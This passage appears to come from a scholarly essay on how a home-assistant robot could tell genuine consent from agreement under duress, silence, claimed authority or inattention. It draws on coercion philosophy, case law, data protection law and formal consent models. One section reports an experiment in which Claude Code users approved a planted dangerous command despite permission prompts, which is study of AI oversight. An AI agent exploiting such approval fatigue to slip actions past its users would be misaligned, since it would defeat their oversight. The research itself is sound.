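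He says the same about a job accepted out of poverty. Someone close to starvation wants to be able to take even an unattractive job, and would be worse off if employers had to treat the acceptance as void. Nozick also argued that such workers are not coerced, since their employers act within their rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, objected that this makes coercion an essentially moral concept, and proposed judging it instead by what the proposer has prevented.

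Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who accepts work for a pittance. The job offer is coercive if the employer has stopped her from building a boat, because she would have had something better without his interference, but not if he merely found her there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in stopping her from leaving, not in the job offer. This distinction may not matter for judging consent. The employer owes her the freedom to leave, so he can't rely on an agreement she made only because he took that freedom away.

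A robot that looked only at the latest proposal would miss pressure created by earlier actions. Ada's nephew might send away her home help and hide her phone in the morning, then offer in the afternoon to do her shopping if she gives him her card. The offer improves her situation at that point, but she needs it only because of what he did earlier.

Philosophers disagree more about generous offers when the person making them did not cause the need. Feinberg describes a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother sleeps with him, and calls this coercive because the mother has no acceptable way to refuse. But the millionaire doesn't owe her the treatment, so under the entitlement standard he has made an offer rather than a threat. Many philosophers would say that he is exploiting her, taking unfair advantage of her weak position. Joan McGregor goes further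 and says that a stronger party coerces someone if it takes advantage of their dependence on it to avoid a serious evil, whoever caused that dependence.

On Feinberg's view, coercion depends on the pressure a person feels, which is an advantage because a robot might be able to estimate that pressure. But the view treats any sufficiently tempting offer as coercive. If a developer offered Ada ten times what her house is worth, she might find it impossible to refuse, yet her consent to the sale could still be valid. The view would also count someone terrified of being patted on the back as coerced by the threat of a pat.

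So neither a large reward nor a deep need amounts to duress. Acting on someone's agreement can still be wrong if it exploits them, and seriously wrong, as in the sexual example. A robot should therefore not conclude that acting on an agreement is acceptable just because it has found no threat.

### Threats to do something lawful

Blackmail is a hard case for the entitlement standard. If Ada has been driving without a licence, her nephew is entitled to report her, and she has no right to his silence. Reporting her would therefore leave her no worse off than she is entitled to be. But if he demands her bank card in exchange for his silence and she hands it over, most people would say she acts under duress.

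Wertheimer handles such cases by separating the morality of an action from the morality of a proposal. It may be fine to do something but wrong to use it as leverage. Kiener and Patterson illustrate this with *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke*, a 1954 case in which a creditor threatened to start an unrelated criminal prosecution unless the debtor agreed to pay. The court held that such an agreement was void even if the debtor owed the money. In *Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018), an English court asked whether the defendant had reasonable grounds for the demand, and whether reasonable and honest people would think the threat a proper way to reinforce the demand.

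Kiener and Patterson object that this shifts the dispute to what "reasonable" means. They argue instead that someone who breaks the norms for properly obtaining consent disqualifies himself from relying on it. But we would still have to say what those norms are. In practice it helps to ask how the threatened act is connected to the demand. A creditor who says "pay me or I'll sue" is threatening to use the procedure that exists for collecting debts. A nephew who wants to protect other drivers would have no reason to drop the matter in exchange for a bank card.

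On the entitlement standard, a relative's threat to stop visiting does not usually invalidate consent, because people may generally decide whom to visit and on what terms, much as Dougherty's disgruntled customer may take his business away from the nightclub. If Ada lends her nephew the card because he threatens to stop visiting and she would miss him, he has behaved badly, but her consent is valid. It is not valid if he is threatening to break a duty he has taken on. For example, if he brings her insulin and nobody else can do it that week, he owes her at least enough notice to find someone else, and staying away without giving it would endanger her health.

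Stephen White offers a stronger objection to emotional blackmail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a coercer makes the victim responsible for preventing the threatened act, and that this burden can be unfair even when the act would wrong nobody else. His clearest example is a threat of self-harm. If the nephew says he will hurt himself unless Ada gives him the card, he makes her responsible for his safety, which gives the robot good reason to treat the threat as duress. The argument is less convincing if he threatens to stop visiting, since family members adjust their behaviour all the time to keep one another's company.

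The law calls it undue influence when someone abuses a relationship of trust or dependence to get an agreement, which can happen without any threat. Ada's nephew may have managed her bills for so long that she signs whatever he puts in front of her. A robot that listened only for threats would miss this, though her agreement may be no more valid than one she gave out of fear.

### How courts draw the line

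In English law, someone who wants to set aside a contract for duress must show that the pressure was illegitimate and that it caused them to agree. In cases of economic pressure they must also show that they had no reasonable alternative.

A threat of violence counts as duress if it was one of the victim's reasons for agreeing, even if there were others. The Privy Council in London established this in 1973 in *Barton v Armstrong*. Armstrong, the chairman of an Australian property company, had threatened the life of Barton, its managing director. Barton signed a deed under which the company would pay Armstrong $140,000 and buy his shares for another $180,000. An Australian appeal court rejected Barton's claim because he had not proved that the threats made him sign. The Privy Council reversed that ruling and held that once the victim has proved the threat, the person who made it has to show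 that it contributed nothing to the victim's decision. The two dissenting judges largely agreed about the law but thought the threats had played no part in Barton's decision.

This rule suits a robot well. It matches Nozick's condition that avoiding the threat be part of the person's reason for acting, and the robot doesn't have to estimate how much of Ada's decision came from fear and how much from affection.

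Courts are far more tolerant of lawful commercial pressure. The leading English decision, summarised in the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), concerned Times Travel, an agency that sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan. Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline operating them, and several agents claimed that it owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end the contract, both of which it was entitled to do. Times Travel would otherwise have gone out of business, so it signed a new contract that waived its claims. It later sued for the commission and argued duress.

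The trial judge agreed with Times Travel, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court did not. Lord Hodge, for the majority, said that English courts had recognised duress by lawful acts in only two situations. In one, the defendant exploits knowledge of a crime by the claimant or someone close to them. In the other, a defendant who faces a civil claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a vulnerable position and force them to waive the claim. Scottish Legal News' *Travel agent loses Supreme Court appeal alleging lawful economic duress by monopoly* quotes his conclusion that the airline had engaged in "hard-nosed commercial negotiation" but had not used reprehensible means.

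Lord Burrows reached the same result by a different test. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, he would call a lawful threat illegitimate if the defendant deliberately made the other party more vulnerable to a demand and then made that demand in bad faith. Lord Hodge did not think bad faith was necessary. The barristers at Gatehouse Chambers explain that his approach comes from the older law of undue influence. He looked for conduct that makes it unconscionable to enforce the agreement.

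Both judges would probably find duress if Ada's nephew used her driving against her. His threat clearly fits the first situation Lord Hodge describes, and he could hardly claim in good faith that she owed him the card. Lord Hodge also stressed that English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts and no doctrine of unequal bargaining power, so courts tolerate hard bargaining. A robot's designer should not copy that tolerance into the home, because a court that finds duress too readily makes contracts unreliable for everyone, while a robot that does so usually causes only a delay.

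### Freely given consent in data protection law

European data protection law is stricter and can reject consent even when nobody has made a threat. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) wrote in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* that people's habit of clicking "I agree" to anything on the web undermined the law's earlier consent requirement in practice.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced those rules in 2018, requires consent to be "freely given". Under its preamble, people must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and an organisation should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. Article 7(4) requires close attention to whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. The European Data Protection Board, which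 brings together the national regulators, gave the example in its 2020 guidelines of a photo-editing app that works only if users share their location for advertising. Their consent is not valid, because editing photos doesn't require their location.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's dominant position is an important factor in whether its users' consent is valid, but does not by itself make that consent invalid. The court also said that users must be able to refuse unnecessary data use without giving up the service, if need be by paying an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between paying and accepting tracking for advertising. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million over such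 a choice in 2025, under a separate law on digital markets.

The app's developer does not owe anyone free photo editing, so on Wertheimer's test it has only made an offer. The consent is still invalid under data protection law, because the developer could easily have separated the two requests. The regulation does not apply to purely household activities, but it is useful there too to ask whether a condition is necessary. If Ada's nephew refuses to do her shopping without full use of her account, when £40 in cash would cover it, the robot has reason to wonder what he wants the account for.

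### Does the robot need a moral theory?

A designer may object that the entitlement standard requires too much of a robot. A robot can learn what usually happens by observation, but it seems to need a moral theory to know what people owe one another, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Some have tried to define coercion without moral terms, partly for this reason.

Those definitions do not help with consent. Kiener notes that they have an advantage in other contexts because, under them, a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even though the officer is in the right. But he reports that their defenders often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent, and that they may have to add a moral or other value judgement. A robot that used predictions as its baseline would also be making a moral choice, because it would treat Ada's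 regular beatings as an acceptable starting point.

The robot needs to know who is entitled to what before the question of duress arises. It must ask before handing over Ada's card but not before handing the nephew his own coat, and it can't tell these cases apart without knowing whose things they are. That knowledge is also most of what it needs to recognise a threat.

This knowledge can be a list rather than a theory. People with very different moral views agree that nobody may hit Ada, lock her in, steal from her, destroy her belongings or spread lies about her, and the law forbids these acts too. Most clear threats are threats to do one of these acts. The robot can mark disputed cases, such as the millionaire's offer, as disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself allowed several baselines and chose between them depending on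 what was at issue.

The objection still has some force, because a list taken from the law will repeat the law's injustices. Nozick's slave owner could have said that the law allowed the beatings. John Stuart Mill wrote of a time when a wife's earnings belonged to her husband and the law compelled her to live with him. He thought there was some ground for regarding everything she did as coerced. A robot in that household would have found that the wife had no legal entitlement for her husband to violate. Robot designers must therefore decide which entitlements to include, and defend those decisions openly.

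### The questions in order

A designer could have the robot work through these questions about any pressure it knows of:

1. Has someone attached a consequence to refusing? Illness and poverty alone don't count, unless the person seeking agreement caused the need or is blocking other help.
2. Was avoiding the consequence any part of the reason for agreeing?
3. Would the consequence leave the person worse off than they are entitled to be, whatever usually happens to them?
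4. If not, is someone using a lawful harm, such as reporting or exposing them, to back an unrelated demand, or unfairly making them responsible for preventing self-harm?
5. Is the consequence more than trivial, given what the person is agreeing to?

The pressure is duress if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 5 are yes and the answer to either 3 or 4 is also yes. Otherwise, the robot should still consider exploitation and undue influence.

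In one version of Ada's story, her nephew has threatened to break her wrist if she refuses to lend him the card. This is duress because he has attached a consequence to refusal, the threat is at least part of her reason for agreeing, and she is entitled not to be hurt. It is still duress if he hits her every week or if she might have lent him the card anyway.

In another version, he says he will stop visiting if Ada refuses, and she agrees because she would be lonely. This is not duress, because he doesn't owe her the visits and is withholding a favour rather than threatening her with harm. If he also brings her medicine, or has come to control most of her decisions, the robot should reconsider, because he may be threatening to withhold something he owes her or exerting undue influence.

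In the last version, he threatens to report her for driving without a licence. He may lawfully do so, but her driving has nothing to do with the card, so she is under duress when she agrees to hand it over. If he had instead threatened to report her unless she stopped driving, the demand would be closely connected to the threat. If she then told the robot to lock away the car keys, the robot could treat her instruction as valid consent.

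## Other behaviour that looks like agreement but is not consent

Ada's nephew could get the card without threatening her. He might tell the robot that she doesn't mind, while she sits there and says nothing. He might say that the bank has put him in charge of her account. Or he might wait until the robot has asked her thirty questions in one afternoon and she is saying yes to all of them. Asking the questions about duress would not reveal a problem in any of these cases, because nobody has attached a consequence to refusing. But Ada's silence may not express consent. If she believes him about the bank, she may think she has nothing to decide. And after thirty questions, she may have stopped listening by the time the robot asks about the card.

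### Silence and stillness

A frightened person may be unable to object. Extreme fear can cause tonic immobility, an involuntary, temporary loss of movement, often with trembling, numbness and an inability to speak. Many animals react this way when a predator has caught them and resistance has failed.

*Tonic immobility during sexual assault* (Möller, Söndergaard and Helström, 2017) studied women who had come to Stockholm's emergency clinic for rape victims within a month of an assault. Of 1,047 eligible women, 317 agreed to take part and 298 completed the questionnaire on immobility, on average 19 days after the assault. They rated seven items from 0 to 6, such as how far they had felt frozen, been unable to move though nobody was restraining them, or been unable to scream, which gave a total score out of 42. Scores above 21 counted as significant immobility, which 70% of the women reported,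 and scores of 28 or more counted as extreme immobility, which 48% reported.

This does not show that 70% of rape victims cannot move, because the seven items also cover feeling cold, numb, detached from oneself and afraid of dying. A woman could in principle reach the threshold without any paralysis. Fewer than a third of the eligible women took part, all the participants had sought help, and the researchers relied on their memories of an event from which many had felt detached. Earlier, smaller studies found significant immobility in 37% to 52% of victims. Even if the true figure is 37%, stillness is too common among people being attacked for an observer to treat it as a sign of consent.

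*Structural Validity of the Tonic Immobility Scale*, a study of two large Brazilian samples, mentions reports of the reaction outside sexual assault, in armed robberies and road accidents. A terrified person may also go with an attacker. For *I did not scream. i could not; i was terrified*, Gbahabo, Duma and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 women in Nigeria who had been raped. The full title quotes one who could not scream and "just followed" the men, which a passer-by could have mistaken for agreement.

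Since November 2025, French criminal law has barred anyone from inferring consent solely from a victim's silence or lack of reaction. The final text, in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi modifiant la définition pénale du viol* (2025), also requires consent to be free, informed, specific, given beforehand and revocable, and requires courts to assess it in light of the circumstances. In 2019, experts who monitor a European convention on violence against women had warned France that its courts had difficulty with cases in which the victim froze.

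The original bill would have ruled out any deduction of consent from silence or a lack of resistance. The bill's two rapporteurs, Garin and Riotton (2025), later added the word "solely" in *Amendement n° CL55* so as not to limit what a judge may consider, which means silence can still count alongside other evidence. They were following the advice of the Conseil d'État, which reviews draft laws. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2025) also explains that the reform does not oblige anyone to obtain explicit, formal consent. Courts should ask whether the accused made sure that the other person consented. Neither marriage nor an earlier contract allows the accused to presume consent.

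A robot could adopt the same rule. If Ada says nothing while her nephew asks for the card, the robot should look for something else she did that an unwilling person would be unlikely to do. Her fondness for her nephew is not enough to infer consent. Her silence is also weaker evidence of consent if he has hurt her before. In the Swedish study, 62% of the women who reported extreme immobility had been sexually assaulted before, compared with 45% of the others.

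In *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.* (1891), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts had more evidence of consent than Mary O'Brien's silence. Simons's version, in which there is a nurse and O'Brien confides her objection to a friend, is simpler than the one in the court's opinion. About 200 women lined up below deck in front of the ship's surgeon, who checked their arms for vaccination marks. He found none on O'Brien's arm and said that she should be vaccinated. She told him that she already had been, but that it had left no mark. He said he would vaccinate her again, and she held up her arm. She never told him that she didn't want it, and she later used his certificate to get through quarantine at Boston. The court ruled that he could be guided only by her "overt acts and the manifestations of her feelings", and that his conduct was lawful.

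A raised arm is much better evidence of consent than stillness, because people don't usually offer an arm for a vaccination they don't want. But O'Brien had just given the surgeon a reason not to vaccinate her. He could have taken a few seconds to ask whether she still wanted it, and a robot in his place should ask. The court was deciding whether anyone owed her damages, and a robot that acts only with permission needs stronger evidence of consent than that decision required. According to the opinion, passengers who arrived without a certificate also faced detention in quarantine or vaccination by the port physician, so O'Brien may have raised her arm because she saw no better way of getting into the country.

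### No acceptable way to refuse

Philosophers have argued about this problem for centuries, because governments claim the consent of people who never gave it in words. John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels freely on its roads tacitly consents to its government while doing so. A robot's designer might similarly reason that Ada accepts being filmed because she stays in the room with the camera.

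David Hume argued in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract" that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would have to leap into the ocean to get away from the captain. Such a man will stay on board whether or not he accepts the captain's authority, so his staying doesn't show that he accepts it.

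The patient who needs surgery to survive has no good alternative either, but she asks for the operation and signs the form, while the passenger has only failed to jump. When people have no good alternative, an observer has to ask what they accept, because their behaviour doesn't show it. If Ada can't easily leave the room, the robot should ask her about the camera.

The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), set out when silence or inaction does amount to consent. His example is a board meeting. The chairman proposes moving next week's meeting to another day and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented, because five conditions hold:

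1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the people concerned know this.
2. They have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If any of the first three conditions fails, a person may be silent only because they haven't realised that anyone is waiting for an answer. If objecting is very difficult or dangerous, they may stay silent even though they know others will take it as consent. Simmons concluded that few citizens have tacitly consented to their governments, largely because nobody presented them with a choice.

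Everyday cases fail the conditions too. Sarathy and colleagues describe a businessman who seizes another man's hand and shakes it before the other man can object. They also describe a diner who has never been to an expensive restaurant and finds it strange when a waiter folds the napkin she left on the table. She did not know that anyone might take leaving it there as an invitation to fold it.

Sarathy and his co-authors describe a taxi passenger who says nothing as the driver enters a part of town that holds bad memories for her. She could probably object without much difficulty or risk, but the driver never told her that there was a choice of routes, and by the time she recognises the streets, she is already there. They call her consent absent or, at best, reluctant, and note that the law is unclear on whether the driver had a duty to offer alternatives. The driver could have made her silence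 far more informative by naming the route at the start and asking whether it suited her.

An observer can apply Simmons's conditions by asking what the person would have had to do to refuse, whether they knew it, and what would have happened to them if they had refused. Suppose the robot announces that it will give the nephew the card in one minute unless Ada objects. If she is awake and can hear it, her silence may meet the first four conditions. It fails the fifth if she relies on him for her insulin and has reason to think that he will stop bringing it if she objects.

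### Giving way to claimed authority

Some people agree because they believe they have no right to refuse. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), four white law officers went to the rural home of Hattie Leath, a 66-year-old Black widow, to look for evidence against her grandson. One of them said he had a search warrant. She told them to go ahead and opened the door, and they found a rifle in the kitchen. When the defence tried to keep the rifle out of the trial, the prosecutor relied on her consent rather than a warrant.

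The US Supreme Court ruled that Leath had not validly consented. Prosecutors must prove that consent was voluntary, and they cannot do so by showing only "acquiescence to a claim of lawful authority". An officer who claims to have a warrant is in effect telling the occupant that she has no right to resist. The court called this coercive, though nobody had threatened Leath.

Leath testified that nobody forced her and that she let the officers search of her own free will because she thought her grandson was innocent. She also said that she had believed the officer about the warrant. She may well have been willing, and would perhaps have agreed to a polite request. But nobody made one, so her "go ahead" could not show what she would have said if she had thought the decision was hers.

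The same problem arises if Ada's nephew says the bank has put him in charge of her account and she answers, "Oh, all right then." He may not need her consent if he is telling the truth, and if he is lying, she has agreed only because he deceived her about who gets to decide. Either way, the robot would learn more by checking his claim with the bank than by interpreting her answer.

In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court declined to require police to tell people that they may refuse a search. It treated knowledge of the right to refuse as one factor among several, partly because it thought a detailed warning would be impractical in informal encounters. That concern applies less to a household robot, which can tell Ada that the card is hers and that she can say no. Telling her is worthwhile because experiments suggest that observers underestimate how hard people find it to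 refuse. An observer should also check whether the person heard a request or an announcement. Ada may not think she has a choice if she hears "I've come for the card" instead of "May I have the card?"

### Agreement without attention or understanding

In 2013 a German company called Planet49 ran an online lottery. The entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place advertising cookies, small files for tracking what people do on the web. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a user who left the box ticked had not validly consented. The court reasoned that nobody could tell objectively whether such a user had agreed, since they might not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough either, because consent to cookies has to be specific.

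Requiring people to tick the box themselves solves only part of the problem. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) notes in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* that people click OK out of habit. An active click therefore doesn't show that the user knew what they were agreeing to.

People who work with AI agents behave in much the same way. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs code on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

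Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

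Fatigue could explain that fall, but not why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even near the start. Some may not have understood it. The testers also knew that they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the basic method was sound because it tested whether people's answers changed when the request did, and someone who would have said yes to anything has not really considered what they are approving.

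If Ada has said yes to everything since lunch, the robot can check whether she is listening by asking something she can't answer with yes, such as how much money she wants her nephew to have. It could hardly test her by planting dangerous requests. It could also ask fewer, larger questions. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. This gives Demski another reason not to have the robot ask about every movement, since its owner would soon stop paying attention.

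People can also choose in advance not to be asked. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let the agent run certain commands without approval. Such a rule can express real consent to a range of ordinary actions, as in Demski's example of the trip for bananas. But someone who tells an agent to stop asking about routine commands has not agreed to let it delete the company's records.

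Other people pay full attention but cannot make the decision. AP-HP's *Loi n° 2025-1057 du 6 novembre 2025* (2025), a note on the new French rape law from the Paris public hospitals, gives people who are drugged or unconscious as examples of victims whose silence is not evidence of consent. An observer can ask someone who is awake and talking to explain in their own words what will happen and what the alternative is. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A person may have capacity for one decision but not another. If Ada developed dementia, she might still be able to choose her lunch when she could no longer judge whether to sell her house. Under the Act, people should also not be treated as incapable merely because they decide unwisely.

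### Wants formed under pressure

Suppose finally that Ada is alert, knows she can refuse and truly wants her nephew to have the card. She wants this because her parents punished her whenever she kept anything for herself, and after seventy years she prefers to give things away. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone formed it by adjusting to bad circumstances. The political theorist Jon Elster compared such preferences to those of the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour.

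On the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a similar person, who offers a visitor an ornament because an unjust society or a bullying family has made her extremely altruistic. He thinks accepting the ornament would be wrong, though less wrong than taking it without an offer or getting it by threats. Her preference is not wrong in itself, since people can also become generous in admirable ways, so he looks for the problem in how she acquired it.

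But Pettigrew does not think that unjust pressure always undermines later consent. He imagines Holt, who has never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and pressure from a partner. While raising the child, Holt comes to see the work differently. Games that had seemed dull and repetitive, for example, now seem a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective. Holt's preference changed through close attention to what raising a child is like, and Holt was free to reach a different view. The owner of the ornament had no such freedom, because her family or society would have punished her for wanting to keep things.

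An observer following Pettigrew would ask whether the person had been able to consider other ways of living, and what would have happened if they had preferred one of them. This is much harder to find out than whether Ada heard a question, because a robot that arrived last year knows little about her childhood. The robot would also need to judge which pressures were unjust, since most parents put some pressure on their children, such as scolding them when they refuse to share.

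Some philosophers object that discounting what people want on such grounds is disrespectful. In her 2002 essay "Minds of Their Own", Uma Narayan discusses women in a religious community in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil themselves in public. She argues that these women know the costs, complain about the discomfort, and see what they gain by complying, though outsiders may assume they have simply absorbed the rules. She proposes that the state should treat a choice as autonomous if an adult with no serious impairment makes it without outright coercion. In "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009), Elizabeth Barnes raises a related worry that if others can dismiss preferences as adaptive, they can dismiss what disabled people say about being content with their lives.

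These objections are strong reasons for a robot not to overrule Ada because of her upbringing. Her parents would not let her decide what to do with her own things, and a robot that set aside her gifts as the product of a bad childhood would be doing something similar. Pettigrew's argument is more persuasive as advice to the person who benefits. A visitor who declines an ornament takes very little away from its owner, and Ada's nephew, who knows how the family brought her up, could decline the card. But a surgeon who turned away a patient because society had taught the patient to value only productive work might be denying her a cure.

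The robot can respond to its doubts without discounting her answer. It can mention that she could give her nephew cash instead, or that she is free to keep the card, and then do as she says. If she has heard the alternatives and still wants to give him the card, the robot should accept that as her consent, unless it has another reason for doubt.

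## How to build duress into the inference

A designer can write rules for when a yes counts as consent, or give the robot a statistical model of how people choose, so that it can work backwards from Ada's choice to what she wants. A good design needs both. Rules suit the moral part of the problem, because the robot can't learn what Ada's nephew owes her from any amount of data about her. But the robot will also rarely know for certain whether anyone has threatened her, and a statistical model can handle that factual uncertainty.

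### Formal models of consent

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, complained that computer systems record consent without any way to reason about it. He drew nine criteria for valid consent from law and philosophy. The person must communicate her consent visibly and give it of her own free will, which he explains as acting without being coerced. She must be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to consent and have true beliefs about the relevant facts. She must meet legal requirements such as a minimum age. The recipient must not subjugate her (Singh's criterion of power) or mislead her.

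The free will and power criteria give different answers in Ada's case. The power criterion concerns only whether the recipient of the consent has subjugated the person giving it. If the recipient is the robot, Ada's yes passes, because the robot has not subjugated her. Her yes fails the free will criterion, which doesn't specify who does the coercing. A designer who used only the power criterion because free will seemed too vague to program would therefore miss duress by third parties.

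Singh classes both visibility and free will as objective matters, but a robot can't tell whether a yes was given freely just by hearing it. He gives no procedure for checking the criteria and leaves this to researchers. He also notes that legal writing on consent is mostly about past actions, whereas a machine has to judge consent before it acts.

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) takes up part of that task. It represents each consent as a record with five parts: the giver, the receiver, the norms they have agreed on, the receiver's stated goal and the action. The norms normally include an authorisation, which permits the action while some condition holds, and a commitment by the receiver to achieve the goal. The main example is an early Facebook feature that suggested who was in a photo and allegedly stored users' biometric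 data without consent. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan a photo and suggest a name for as long as the account exists, but Facebook may not store the biometric data because the user never agreed to that.

Each consent then has seven possible states. It begins as Negotiating, and becomes Active if the two parties agree or Deferred if they don't. An Active consent becomes Honoured if the parties fulfil all the norms, Violated if someone breaks one, Unrealised if it expires before anyone uses it, or Renegotiate if someone withdraws.

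The model does not represent coercion. None of its states or nine worked cases involves a threat, and threats are mentioned only once, in a discussion of earlier work. Whether a consent becomes Active depends on a function called "negotiate", which returns success or failure, and Apeiron and colleagues do not specify how it works. If the robot asks Ada for permission to hand over the card and she says yes out of fear, the negotiation succeeds. Once her nephew has the card, the robot can record the consent as Honoured. The record includes only a giver and a receiver, with no separate role for a coercer.

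Apeiron and colleagues say that their model can identify insincere consent and deception. That claim is plausible when a receiver states one goal and pursues another, because doing so breaks a commitment. But under duress, everyone may do exactly what they said they would do, so there may be no broken commitment to detect.

A designer who wants to add duress to the model could forbid acting under duress in the background norms, which exist before anyone negotiates. This would be better than adding "nobody is threatening Ada" to the condition in an authorisation. The condition can be any logical formula, so it could include that clause, but the parties negotiate it, and a nephew who can force Ada to agree can also make her leave the clause out. As the model stands, the prohibition would still fail, because newer norms take priority over older ones and the authorisation Ada gave under threat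 would override it. The designer would have to exempt the prohibition from that priority rule and add an eighth state, perhaps called Void, for agreements that were never valid.

Nobody has yet shown how well the model works with real people. Apeiron and colleagues name the lack of user studies as a main limitation, and *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, tests it only in simulations. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), Apeiron plans to extend the model to more than two parties, which might at least allow it to represent a coercer.

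*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, working paper, August 2026) starts from the principle that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, and gives people standing in proportion to their stake in the outcome. In the formula, each affected person has a stake and an indicator, which is 1 if they consent and 0 if they don't. A decision counts as authorised if the people who consent hold a large enough share of the total stake. The axiom itself requires them to hold all of it, so anyone with a stake has a veto.

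Suppose Ada's stake in the card is 9 and her nephew's is 1. If she refuses, the consenting share is 0.1 and the robot must not hand the card over. If she says yes under threat and the robot sets her indicator from her words, the share is 1 and the robbery counts as unanimously authorised under the formula.

Farzulla acknowledges that the indicator cannot distinguish enthusiastic agreement from consent "produced by an unacceptable option set", and that the paper gives no complete account of coercion. Farzulla leaves these matters to whoever applies the formula and advises them to "audit the option set". Someone who picks the less harmful of two imposed alternatives may authorise that choice without authorising the removal of better ones. Farzulla also recommends a separate record for each stage of a decision, including who set the options, who chose and who carried out the choice. The robot's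 log would then list Ada as the person who chose and her nephew as the person who set the options, with nothing to show that she had authorised him to set them.

None of these schemes explains how a program should decide whether a yes is free. A rule about duress has to supply that.

### Presumptions in the Sexual Offences Act

A defeater is a fact that cancels the conclusion that someone has validly consented, even though the signs of agreement remain. A program that uses defeaters draws provisional conclusions. The robot concludes from Ada's yes that she consents, and withdraws that conclusion if it learns of a threat. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when you add more facts.

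The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, as when Ada whispers to the robot that she wants to keep the card. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, if you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall, you can no longer tell that the wall is red by looking at it, though it may be. A threat is mainly an undercutting defeater, because it means Ada would probably have said yes whether or not she wanted to keep the card, but it doesn't prove that she wanted to keep it.

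English criminal law contains defeaters of different strengths. The general definition of consent in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, quoted in the University of Exeter's list of sexual offences, requires agreement by choice from someone with the "freedom and capacity" to choose. The jury has to work out what freedom requires. Sections 75 and 76 make this easier by setting out presumptions for particular circumstances.

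Section 75 applies if the prosecution proves that the defendant did the act, that one of the listed circumstances existed and that the defendant knew this. The list includes violence, fear of immediate violence, unlawful detention and sleep. The court must then presume that the complainant did not consent, unless there is enough evidence to raise a real question about consent. If there is, the presumption no longer applies and the prosecution has to prove the absence of consent in the usual way. The same rule applies to whether the defendant reasonably believed that the complainant consented.

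This section also covers third-party duress, which legal rules often omit. It refers to violence by "any person", so the threat need not come from the defendant. According to the official notes to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, it covers violence and threats against the complainant or somebody else. A defendant who knew that a third party was threatening the complainant's child could therefore not rely on her yes alone.

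The presumption under section 76 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* is conclusive, so no evidence can displace it. It applies when the defendant intentionally deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or got her agreement by impersonating someone she knew personally. *Limiting the scope of the conclusive presumptions in the Sexual Offences Act* (Wortley, 2013) discusses the Court of Appeal decision in *R v B* and the limited circumstances in which this presumption applies.

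Certain lies lead to a conclusive presumption, while violence leads only to a rebuttable one. This may be because someone who is deceived about what an act is has never agreed to that act, whereas nearby violence may occasionally have nothing to do with what two people agreed. Courts also have reason to keep a conclusive presumption narrow, since it leaves the defendant no way to show that a case is unusual.

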